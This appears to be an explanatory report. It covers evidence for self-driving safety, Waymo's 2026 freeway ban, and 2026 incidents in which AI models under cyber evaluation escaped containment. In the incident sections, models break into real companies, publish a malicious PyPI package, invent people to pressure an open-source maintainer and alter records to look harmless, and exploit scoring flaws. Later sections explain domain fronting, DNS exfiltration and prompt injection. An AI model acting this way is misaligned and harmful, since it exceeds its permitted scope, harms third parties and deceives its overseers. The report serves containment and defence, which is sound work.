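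Deaths are rarer still. Kalra and Paddock took the US rate for human drivers in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were no worse. The calculation is the one behind the 3/n rule, with miles in place of runs and the same 95% confidence:

**n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles**

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover the required distance without a death. One death would raise that distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. At the rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

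A developer can have good evidence about injuries long before it has any about deaths. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the formula requires only about 3.9 million miles without an injury.

Larger fleets could now collect this evidence faster. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had 4,488 cars in November 2026. Driving around the clock, as RAND assumed, they would cover 275 million miles in about 102 days. At eight hours a day, they would take about ten months. But a company can only put thousands of cars on the road after somebody has decided that they are safe enough to carry the public, so the evidence about deaths comes too late to inform that decision.

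The calculation also treats the fleet as one unchanging system, but developers update their software often, and an update can introduce a new fault. The human rate used as the benchmark covers all roads and all vehicles, including motorcycles, while a robotaxi stays within its operational design domain. A fair comparison would use human drivers on the same roads in similar conditions.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

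Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In the same autumn, California banned them from its freeways. Waymo's figure can be accurate despite the ban, because a car can be much safer than people on average and still handle one uncommon situation badly.

Waymo's cars have had trouble with one uncommon situation, closed freeway lanes. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), they were involved in eight incidents in such lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 9 November, three cars drove into an active construction zone on Highway 101, an example of the shared errors described earlier. The next day, another car briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents, but road crews work in such zones on foot, and a good average record does little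 to protect them.

California's DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and changed the company's deployment permit on 11 November to exclude freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reported that this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway trips in California over safety problems. The restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

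Waymo still operates on ordinary streets in 15 US cities. When it expands, it starts with closed-course trials and then tests in phases on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The freeway ban narrowed Waymo's operational design domain without closing the service. A regulator can impose such a limit only if the developer can reliably enforce it across its whole fleet.

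Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on 19 November, and Rivers reports that each appears to cover the entire fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo still had no permanent remedy for it at the end of the month. The other concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal and something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had already finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November.

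A software update can reach every car quickly, but it may not fix the problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a new NHTSA inquiry into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. Waymo had updated its software in late 2025 to prevent this, yet most of the violations happened after the company said the update was in place. NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a collision in January 2026 in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. A developer should test a fix as carefully as a new feature, and keep any limits it added after the failure until it has the test results.

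### Permission before release

Biologists work under stricter rules about when an experiment may leave the laboratory. European Union law sorts work with genetically modified microorganisms into four classes of risk, with a level of containment for each. The lowest level requires little beyond good laboratory practice, while the highest requires an airlock, a shower and filters on the air entering and leaving. Scientists who are unsure which class applies must use the stricter measures unless they can justify weaker ones to the authorities.

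Permission for laboratory work doesn't cover a field trial, which needs separate consent under a different EU directive. That directive calls for scientists to loosen containment and enlarge the release step by step, and only if their evaluation of the earlier steps shows that it is safe to continue. Waymo could call its cars off the freeways, but a modified organism may reproduce and spread once it is outdoors. AI developers would find it hard to copy the biologists' whole system, which relies on knowing roughly how dangerous an organism is before the work begins, though they could more easily adopt its rule for doubtful cases.

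The EU's AI Act requires a milder form of advance permission. Article 60 allows developers to test certain high-risk AI systems in real conditions before they go on sale. The developer must submit a test plan to the national market surveillance authority and obtain its approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the developer may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out. The test can last up to six months and be extended once for another six. Qualified people must oversee it and be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. After a serious incident, the developer has to reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test.

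Article 61 requires the developer to get informed consent from the people who take part. The developer must tell them beforehand what the test is for, how long it will last and how they can ask for a decision to be reversed. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Article 60 exempts some police tests where asking for consent would defeat the purpose, but these tests must not harm the people involved.

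Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, but not these two articles.

As enacted in 2024, Article 60 covers a list of sensitive uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring. It leaves cars to vehicle-approval law and does not cover an agent that only manages somebody's email. Its consent rule suits a job applicant whose CV an experimental system will rank, because the developer knows who the applicant is and can ask. Nobody could have asked the woman in Tempe for consent, and strangers who receive an agent's messages or own the websites it visits are closer to her position than to the applicant's. Limits on the agent, rather than consent, therefore have to protect them.

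### How far the comparison holds for agents

A self-driving car is in one place at a time, can only go so fast, and has a known company operating it. Police can see it, bystanders can film it, and a regulator can ban it from one type of road. An AI agent, by contrast, can act on thousands of accounts within minutes, and the people affected may not know that an AI system was involved or which company ran it. Much of the evidence against Waymo and Cruise came from public roads, where there were witnesses and cameras. An agent's mistakes may leave no trace except in its operator's logs, so outsiders are less likely to notice a problem that the operator misses or conceals.

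In other ways, agents are easier to test safely than cars. An engineer can copy a database, let the agent work on the copy and inspect the damage. The agent can draft emails that nobody sends or make payments with play money. If it fails, the engineer restores the copy and tries again. If every action counted as a run, the invented company could also collect its 300,000 clean runs in three days, using copies of its systems and exposing no customers. The result would hold only for similar tasks.

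Public testing is generally harder to justify for AI agents than for self-driving cars. Carmakers can argue that they have no substitute for real streets, but a company whose agent edits files or issues refunds can usually test it on a copy of the system. The carmakers' argument is stronger for agents that deal with strangers, because a copy of a website doesn't include the people who use it, and a simulated attacker may be less inventive than a real one.

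The operational design domain carries over well to AI agents. It would list which accounts, websites and commands an agent may use unattended, how much money it may handle and during which hours it may work. The Tempe crash shows that such a list is not enough by itself, because the car was inside its domain when it killed someone. A company also needs evidence that the agent can cope with the situations it will meet within those limits, and a barrier that still works when the agent and its supervisor both fail.

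## What happened when models under test reached the internet

Between 21 July and 6 August 2026, four organisations disclosed that AI models under test had acted against real people or companies over the internet. They were the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All four cases arose in cyber evaluations. Many such evaluations use a format called capture the flag, in which testers hide a piece of information (the flag) on a machine in a simulated network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it.

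Developers normally release a model with classifiers that block help with cyberattacks. Testers switch these classifiers off because they would block the test, which is meant to show what the model could do for an attacker who had got past them. In September 2026, Anthropic ran the classifiers of three newer models over the transcripts of its incidents. Each one reacted within the first 7,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), probably because the instructions described an attack.

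Testing a model with its filters off changes nearly every term in the formula for expected loss. The share of harmful actions that checks miss rises towards 1. Harmful actions also become more likely, because testers instruct the model to attack something and may repeat an evaluation thousands of times. Containment then has to keep the loss from each harmful action low. Anthropic wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that testing without the usual safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

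Containment was lax by choice at AISI and by oversight at Anthropic and Meta. At OpenAI, a barrier failed.

| Tester or developer | Why the model had access | What it reached | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Staff granted it | An open-source project and several people | AISI | Up to three days to notice, then about an hour to contain |
| Anthropic | An outside tester's environment left it open | Three organisations, plus another party in a case found later | Anthropic | About three months for the oldest of the first three cases, seven for the later find |
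| Meta | The same outside tester left it open | One unnamed company | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI | A barrier failed | Hugging Face, four accounts on other services and OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face | About four days until the intrusion ended, and at least a week until OpenAI knew its models were responsible |

### Access granted on purpose

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the evaluation compared two simulated networks, using seven models over 122 runs. AISI kept the agents away from its own systems but gave them open internet access so they could download tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have.

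On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

They eventually found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, going back to 25 July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

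The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm. It added that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being vigilant, because no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

AISI named four causes that a tester can control. One was open internet access. AISI had accepted this risk for earlier models and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Another was a mistake in the task instructions, which in some runs led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. The mistake explains only part of the behaviour, since agents in other runs did the same with correct instructions.

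AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone or avoid deceiving people. It had not been clear that models with safety training needed these instructions. Finally, the alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no real-time monitor for the evaluation itself. Such a monitor might have stopped the agents on 25 July.

The decision to open the internet connection mattered most, because without it the models could not have reached a stranger's project. Better instructions and a clear prohibition would probably have made the behaviour rarer.

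### Access left open by mistake

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its case. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access and found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. All three occurred in environments run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, machines that Anthropic believed were isolated from the internet were connected to it.

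Anthropic's prompt made matters worse by falsely telling Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. This implied that any system Claude could reach was part of the exercise, so Claude had less reason to check who owned an unfamiliar one. The prompt also set no limits on where to look for the flag.

By the end of August, Anthropic had changed its advice on wording. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company asked testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies even if somebody misconfigures the network and makes such a claim false.

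The three models responded differently when they met signs that their targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the six runs. Irregular had given its fictional target a name that matched a real website. *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that Irregular normally checks for such matches but missed this little-known site. Claude failed to find the flag in the simulated network and came across the real company. It recognised in its reasoning that the site was real but attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and in one run it deleted a user's account.

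Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Early in the run, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, and it never returned to the question.

The package was online for less than an hour, during which 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Mythos 5 had not chosen any of them. Some security companies automatically install new packages to check them for malware, and Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to such companies. One company's scanner exposed its credentials, which the model used to enter the company's database. PyPI's security systems then removed the package. The reach of a public post is hard to estimate, since the number of systems affected here depended on what strangers had set their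 computers to do.

The third model was an internal research model. When its assigned target shut down, it looked for other targets, scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's systems. It later recognised that the company was real and unrelated to the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on the day the review began and had found all three incidents by the next day. The oldest dated from April. On 27 July it notified the affected organisations, and neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything.

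In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident that the review had missed. It happened in January, again in an environment built by Irregular. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but an error in Anthropic's test software kept the command from working. During the run, the model tried to give up seven more times, and it broke into a third party's system and read one person's personal information.

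Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

Meta gave a much shorter account. It said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a Reuters report. The news site The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had also altered the other company's internal environment. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned whether Meta's containment was adequate and asked how the company decides to authorise tests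 with reduced safeguards.

Irregular told Reuters that this was the same fault Anthropic had already disclosed. OpenAI also attributed an incident, separate from the Hugging Face case, to a misconfiguration at Irregular, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. One company's error therefore affected three developers. TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats Anthropic's incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, which is a fair reading of how the models got online. A developer that hires an outside tester needs to check the tester's network for itself, because its competitors may be relying on the same one.

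### A barrier that failed

OpenAI's models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws on its own. The environment gave them no direct internet access, according to OpenAI (2026). The agents got out through an internal service that had internet access so that they could install software. Once online, the agents guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the test's solutions, and they broke into its systems to get them.

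The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, which summarises the technical report OpenAI published in August, agents still ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

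Agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. In a separate test that day, another model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator access. AISI saw something similar when one agent left accounts and instructions in public and later agents used them. Containment therefore includes cleaning up after each run, because later agents can use what earlier ones leave behind to gain more access.

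Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its systems. The Decoder reported that the company had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

About six weeks before the attack, an internal OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI wrote that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". AISI's staff responded to their own alert by ending every run within an hour.

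After the incident, OpenAI tightened controls on its infrastructure, which somewhat slowed its research. It also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model that had driven most of the intrusion, and delayed the release of another, Astra. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8.2% of its runs. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in about one run in 23,500, or 0.004%. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times higher, but its tests were not necessarily 1,900 times more dangerous.

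The two organisations counted different things. AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only runs in which a model got into a real organisation's systems. AISI ran one kind of challenge with internet access. Anthropic pooled every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, and in many of these Claude may have had no reason to look beyond its simulated target.

The mix of models differed too. Mythos 5 took part in 43 of AISI's 122 runs and, by AISI's figures, overstepped in nine of them, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, or 3%. These rates are uncertain because agents that reused an earlier agent's accounts were not independent of it. The problem is worse at OpenAI. In a joint investigation, METR and the safety group Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents were part of one connected episode, so a count of runs would mean little.

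Every count of incidents also depends on how well someone searched. METR (2026) said at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is only mildly reassuring, because Anthropic's first search missed an incident that was already seven months old.

Irregular provides a more useful estimate for planning, reporting that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. But testing a model before release takes at least thousands of simulations. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a tester who ran 10,000 simulations would have a 63% chance of at least one incident.

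### Poor containment and poor judgement

Better containment would have prevented most of these incidents. Anthropic believes that none of its own incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended, and acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, said in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* that the vulnerability in such cases is the environment rather than the model.

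In July, Anthropic mostly agreed, describing its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because Claude had been told that nothing around it was real. In September it withdrew much of that defence, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

By then, the company had replayed parts of the transcripts, sometimes after changing the evidence the model saw. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement for only about 1%. It could recognise the evidence but mostly explained it away once it had committed to a plan.

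Stronger evidence that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. In replays starting just before it would commit to publishing the package, hints that the internet was real raised the share of cases in which it acknowledged this from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead with publishing about 45% of the time, roughly as often as before. It abandoned publishing completely only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

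Anthropic also tested a reminder to stay within the scope of the task. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the next step, and in 40% when it came three steps earlier. AISI was right to list the missing prohibition as a cause, but this result suggests that a rule stated once, at the start of a run with nearly 1,900 actions, may lose its effect.

The research model's decision to stop was at least partly luck. When Anthropic also replayed that moment, the model backed away within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, though it might have stopped later. The decision now looks less impressive than it did in July, when Anthropic took it as a hopeful sign that its latest model had behaved best.

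Opus 4.7 had a different weakness. It rarely raised the question of permission itself. It had already identified the company as real, so more evidence of this made no difference. In the original situation, it kept interacting with the company's site in about 69% of replays. A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

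Some of the behaviour reflects poor test design more than poor judgement. Opus 4.6 tried to quit but could not. When Anthropic gave the research model a way to end an impossible task without penalty, the model always ended the task within four steps of discovering that its target was gone. A working exit is easy to provide and removes one reason for an agent to search elsewhere.

A model with better judgement can behave well even in a badly designed test. AISI gave seven models the same open access, and only two took unsanctioned actions. Anthropic ran one set of replays from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of them, and the newer Claude Opus 5 held back in all of them. Irregular argues that its incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because most leading models could easily have broken into such a poorly protected site.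 That is a reasonable point about ability, but the replays show that models differ greatly in their willingness to use it.

Training may explain some of the difference. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked, and another version without them. It released the second version, partly because employees found it more usable, and now considers that choice a mistake. OpenAI found that models in one training run had sometimes received rewards after exploiting flaws in their environment.

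In the OpenAI case, METR and Redwood Research found that agents worked out a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. But the agents also took some care to avoid damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said that whenever an agent issued a destructive command to a cloud service, it asked only for a simulation of the result.

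Newer models seem to have improved, though it is unclear how much. Anthropic built a simulated version of the incidents in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Both newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI, in later assessments of the AISI incident, agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

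Outside reviewers may help settle such questions. AISI plans to have METR review its case. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

### Sealed or connected test environments

The incidents started a dispute about whether cyber evaluations should have internet access. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, argued in TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) that tests have to resemble the actual threat as closely as possible. Real attackers use the internet to find tools and look things up. A model tested without internet access may score below its real ability, and its developer may then release it with safeguards that are too weak.

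Irregular has an obvious interest in this argument, since it sells such tests and its own errors put models online, but the argument may still be right. A model in a sealed test may also notice that its surroundings are artificial, a weakness that Irregular's argument leaves out. If the newer Claude models take harmful actions only when they believe that nothing is real, a simulation cannot easily show what they would do to a target they believed was real.

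A connected test could show this, but only by exposing someone's real systems to a model without its usual safeguards, before anyone knows how it behaves. The people at risk have not agreed to take part and may never find out. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told TNW that there may be victims nobody knows about. A cyber evaluation can instead include target machines built for the test.

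Federico Charosky, founder of the security company Quorum Cyber, argues that models are already being tested on the internet, whether or not anyone intended it. This is true of the summer's incidents, but it is a better reason to check models' internet connections than to add more of them.

Sealing an environment does not guarantee containment either. OpenAI's agents got out through the one service that had permission to connect, using a flaw that nobody had known about. The models in Irregular's and AISI's environments needed no such flaw, because the connection was already open. OpenAI's barrier therefore did make escape harder, but the exception for that service was its weak point. "Controlled" internet access involves more such exceptions, and the tester has to secure each one against a model that may be very good at finding flaws.

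Faster detection would be of limited help. OpenAI now aims to alert its safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes, but the package that Mythos 5 published spread to 15 systems in less than an hour.

In practice, the two sides are closer than the argument suggests. Anthropic now wants cyber evaluations sealed by default and will consider exceptions where it can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. AISI still wants realistic tests but will require its staff to justify internet access each time. It is therefore most useful to ask testers why they need the connection. AISI opened its network partly so that agents could download tools. Copies of those tools, stored on a machine with no outside connection, would have met that need without letting agents contact any maintainers.

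## Confining code and limiting internet access

Whoever sets up an agent has to decide where its commands run, which files those commands can read or change, and what they can contact over a network. Strict limits on one do little if another stays open. In July, AISI ran its test agents inside virtual machines, and none of them tried to break out, though they had little reason to because they already had internet access.

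### Where the code runs

Every program relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, send data and start other programs. Code that takes over the kernel controls everything on the machine. Sandboxes therefore differ mainly in how well they separate an agent's commands from the kernel of the host, the computer running the sandbox.

| Where commands run | Shared with the host | Main cost | Suited to |
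|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Kernel, programs and most readable files | Little setup, but some tools fail | Everyday coding with the user nearby |
| Container | Kernel | Moderate setup | Unattended work on trusted code |
| Container with its own kernel layer | Hardware and a small part of the kernel | Some programs fail or slow down | Code from strangers |
| Virtual machine | Hardware, through virtualisation software | More setup, fixed memory | Cyber evaluations, unattended work near valuable data |
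| Separate physical machine | Nothing, unless a cable or drive connects them | A spare computer and someone to wipe it | Tests in which the model might break virtualisation software |

With a restricted process, the operating system checks each file or network request from the agent's commands against a set of rules. macOS has a built-in tool for this called Seatbelt, and many Linux products use one called bubblewrap. A container gives the commands their own view of files, processes and networks, so they can't access the host's folders unless someone adds those folders to the container. In both cases, the commands still send requests to the host's kernel, and a flaw in that kernel could let an agent take over the whole machine.

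The program gVisor sits between a container and the host's kernel. It handles most of the container's requests to the kernel itself, so an attack written for the host's kernel reaches gVisor's code instead. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an agent that takes over the machine still has to break through the virtualisation software to reach the host. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates virtual machines as the strongest separation of the options it compares, and the most work to set up.

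Stronger isolation can also slow work or rule some of it out. METR's *Isolation Levels*, a guide to its evaluation sandboxes, describes a virtual machine setup in which a script could start about 35 programs a second, compared with about 410 under looser settings. The delay came from logging each program before it started, rather than from the virtual machine itself, and it disappeared when 64 such scripts ran at once. None of METR's hardened sandboxes can give an agent a graphics processor, which many machine learning tasks need. Those tasks have to run in an ordinary container, and METR advises compensating with measures such as blocking internet access and monitoring more closely.

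A separate physical machine avoids shared hardware, and Babcock and colleagues had such machines in mind when they wrote their 2017 guidelines. But a physical machine is slow to reset, while a virtual machine can return to a saved state within seconds. For most companies, a virtual machine is a better use of the same effort. NVIDIA recommends that agents' sandboxes have a separate kernel, and OpenAI's *Sandbox security* suggests virtual machines to developers who host their own sandboxes.

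### Which files the agent can use

A coding agent usually needs to change files in one project folder and read the programs it runs. Products restrict writing more tightly than reading. By default, Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code lets commands write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, but lets them read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials.

Anthropic points out that limits on file access and limits on network access depend on each other. An agent that can read a password file and connect to the internet can send the password to anyone. An agent with no network access that can write to any file can edit a script that the user's terminal runs at startup. The next time the user opens a terminal, the script runs outside the sandbox with the user's full access.

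Some files inside the project folder pose the same danger. Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code, can run scripts called hooks whenever someone saves a change. If an agent writes a hook, the developer may later run it without knowing it exists. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to hooks, and OpenAI's Codex makes Git's whole folder read-only.

A virtual machine does not protect the project folder if it shares that folder with the host. Docker's agent sandboxes are small virtual machines, but by default the agent works directly on the user's files, and its changes appear on the host immediately, according to Docker's *Default security posture*. It is safer to give the agent a copy of the files and bring back only the changes that someone has reviewed.

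### What the agent can contact

The simplest rule is to block all outbound traffic. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes this as the default for METR's evaluations, where an agent's machine can reach only the other machines in its own test unless someone adds a permission. This rule suits any task for which people can copy in the materials beforehand.

An agent that needs only a few sites can be given an allowlist, a list of the sites it may reach. The sandbox then sends all its traffic to a proxy, a program that checks each destination and passes on only permitted connections. The proxy must run outside the sandbox, because an agent that could edit it could remove the limits.

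Most web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy sees the name of the site but not the contents of the request. Anthropic warns that code in Claude Code's sandbox may be able to exploit this through domain fronting. The code gives the proxy the name of a permitted site, then names a forbidden one inside the encrypted request. If the same hosting company serves both, it may deliver the request to the forbidden site. A proxy that decrypts traffic can catch this, but it takes more work to set up.

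A stricter proxy also limits the kinds of request an agent can make. Web browsers normally use a GET request to fetch a page and a POST request to submit data. METR's proxy accepts only GET and two similar types for sites on a simple allowlist. An exception lets agents download code from GitHub but not upload it.

Websites are supposed to treat GET requests as read-only, but some may not. If opening a link on a site deletes a record or cancels a subscription, an agent can trigger that with a GET request. The agent can also hide data in the page address, as described earlier, or in the request's headers.

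Even a blocked request can leak data if the sandbox allows name lookups. Before connecting to a site, a computer looks up the site's numerical address through the domain name system (DNS), and the query eventually reaches a server run by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain could get an agent to look up a name under it that begins with a stolen password. The attacker's server would receive the password even if the proxy blocked the connection. A domain name can hold up to 253 characters, more than enough for most passwords and keys.

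Open access removes all these limits. It may be reasonable for an agent that holds nothing private and can do little harm, but a model being tested for hacking ability does not meet that description.

### Permitted services are part of the barrier

An allowlist is only as safe as the services on it, as the escape from OpenAI's test environment showed. Attackers can also use a permitted service to receive stolen data. Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in agent, allows every address under googleapis.com by default, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*. Google's cloud storage uses one of those addresses, so an attacker could open a storage account and trick the agent into uploading a project to it.

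An allowlist is safer when it names exact addresses instead of whole domains. Python programmers, for example, download packages from pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org but upload them to upload.pypi.org. Permitting everything under pypi.org would therefore open the upload address, which stays blocked if the list permits only the two exact download addresses.

A sandbox's network rules also have no effect on tools that run outside it. Some model providers offer web search or code execution on their own servers, which can reach the internet even when the agent's sandbox cannot. METR advises evaluators to treat providing such a tool as giving the agent network access.

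### How reading the web causes errors

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the content it processes as one stream of text. Developers train models to prioritize the user's and operator's instructions, but nothing in the stream reliably stops a model from treating a sentence on a web page as a command.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives the example of a user who asks Codex to fix a problem reported on GitHub, a site where developers share code and discuss faults. In the report, someone writes that a command fails and asks the reader to run it and provide the output. The command sends the latest change to the project's code to an outside server. Running a reported command is a normal way to investigate a fault, but an agent that runs this one gives private code to a stranger.

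The command would fail if the network were off or if an allowlist left out the attacker's server. A ban on POST requests would stop this version, but the attacker could rewrite the command to put the code in a web address. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, used the same example when he praised OpenAI's decision to leave internet access off by default.

In June 2025, Simon Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that lets attackers steal data through an AI agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with only two of these is much safer, because an attacker needs data to steal, a way to give the agent instructions, and a way to receive the result. Meta turned this idea into a design rule, the Agents Rule of Two, in October 2025. It says that an agent working without supervision should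 have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, or it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that answers customers' emails has all three capabilities: it reads messages from strangers, sees the company's records and sends replies. The company could remove one by having the agent draft replies for a person to send, or by hiding the records from it. In OpenAI's example, Codex reads a stranger's report and has the user's code, so its internet access is the easiest of the three to remove.

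Meta's version covers more than Willison's because it counts an agent's ability to change things as well as send data. Even so, an agent with only two of the properties can do serious harm. For example, one that reads strangers' text and can delete files may destroy a project without seeing anything private. The rule also doesn't help with overreach, which involves no attacker.

The rule is also hard to follow strictly because almost anything from outside counts as untrusted input, including the instructions that come with a software package. Partial measures can still reduce exposure. For example, Codex by default searches a stored index of web pages instead of fetching live ones. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says this lowers the risk but tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

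### What coding agents allow by default

Most people keep a product's default settings, and these differ considerably.

| Agent | Sandbox by default | Files | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off | With the sandbox on, commands write to the project folder and read almost everything | With the sandbox on, none until someone or something approves a site |
| Codex on the user's computer | On | Commands write to the project folder | Off |
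| Codex in the cloud | OpenAI's container | No access to the user's computer | On during setup, off while the agent works |
| Cursor | On for commands that can run in it | Commands write to the project folder and read almost everything | A built-in list of package and developer sites |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's environment, with a firewall | A copy of the project | A recommended list of package sites |

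The details for Copilot date from April 2026, those for local Codex from June and those for Cursor from November. Vendors often change these details. In October, for example, Cursor added an optional mode that prompts the user before the agent reads files outside the project.

Codex has the strictest defaults of the four products. Its cloud version also deletes any secrets used by the setup scripts before the agent starts work. OpenAI has a slightly looser policy for its own staff, whose agents can reach expected sites but need approval for unfamiliar ones. This suggests that a complete ban on internet access makes daily work difficult.

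Claude Code's default appears the least restrictive, but without the sandbox it normally asks the user before running a command that could change something. The sandbox covers only shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Claude's built-in tools for files and web pages follow separate permission rules, while add-on programs that connect it to other services run with the user's full access. GitHub states that Copilot's firewall also does not cover such add-ons or the setup steps, and that a sophisticated attack may get past it.

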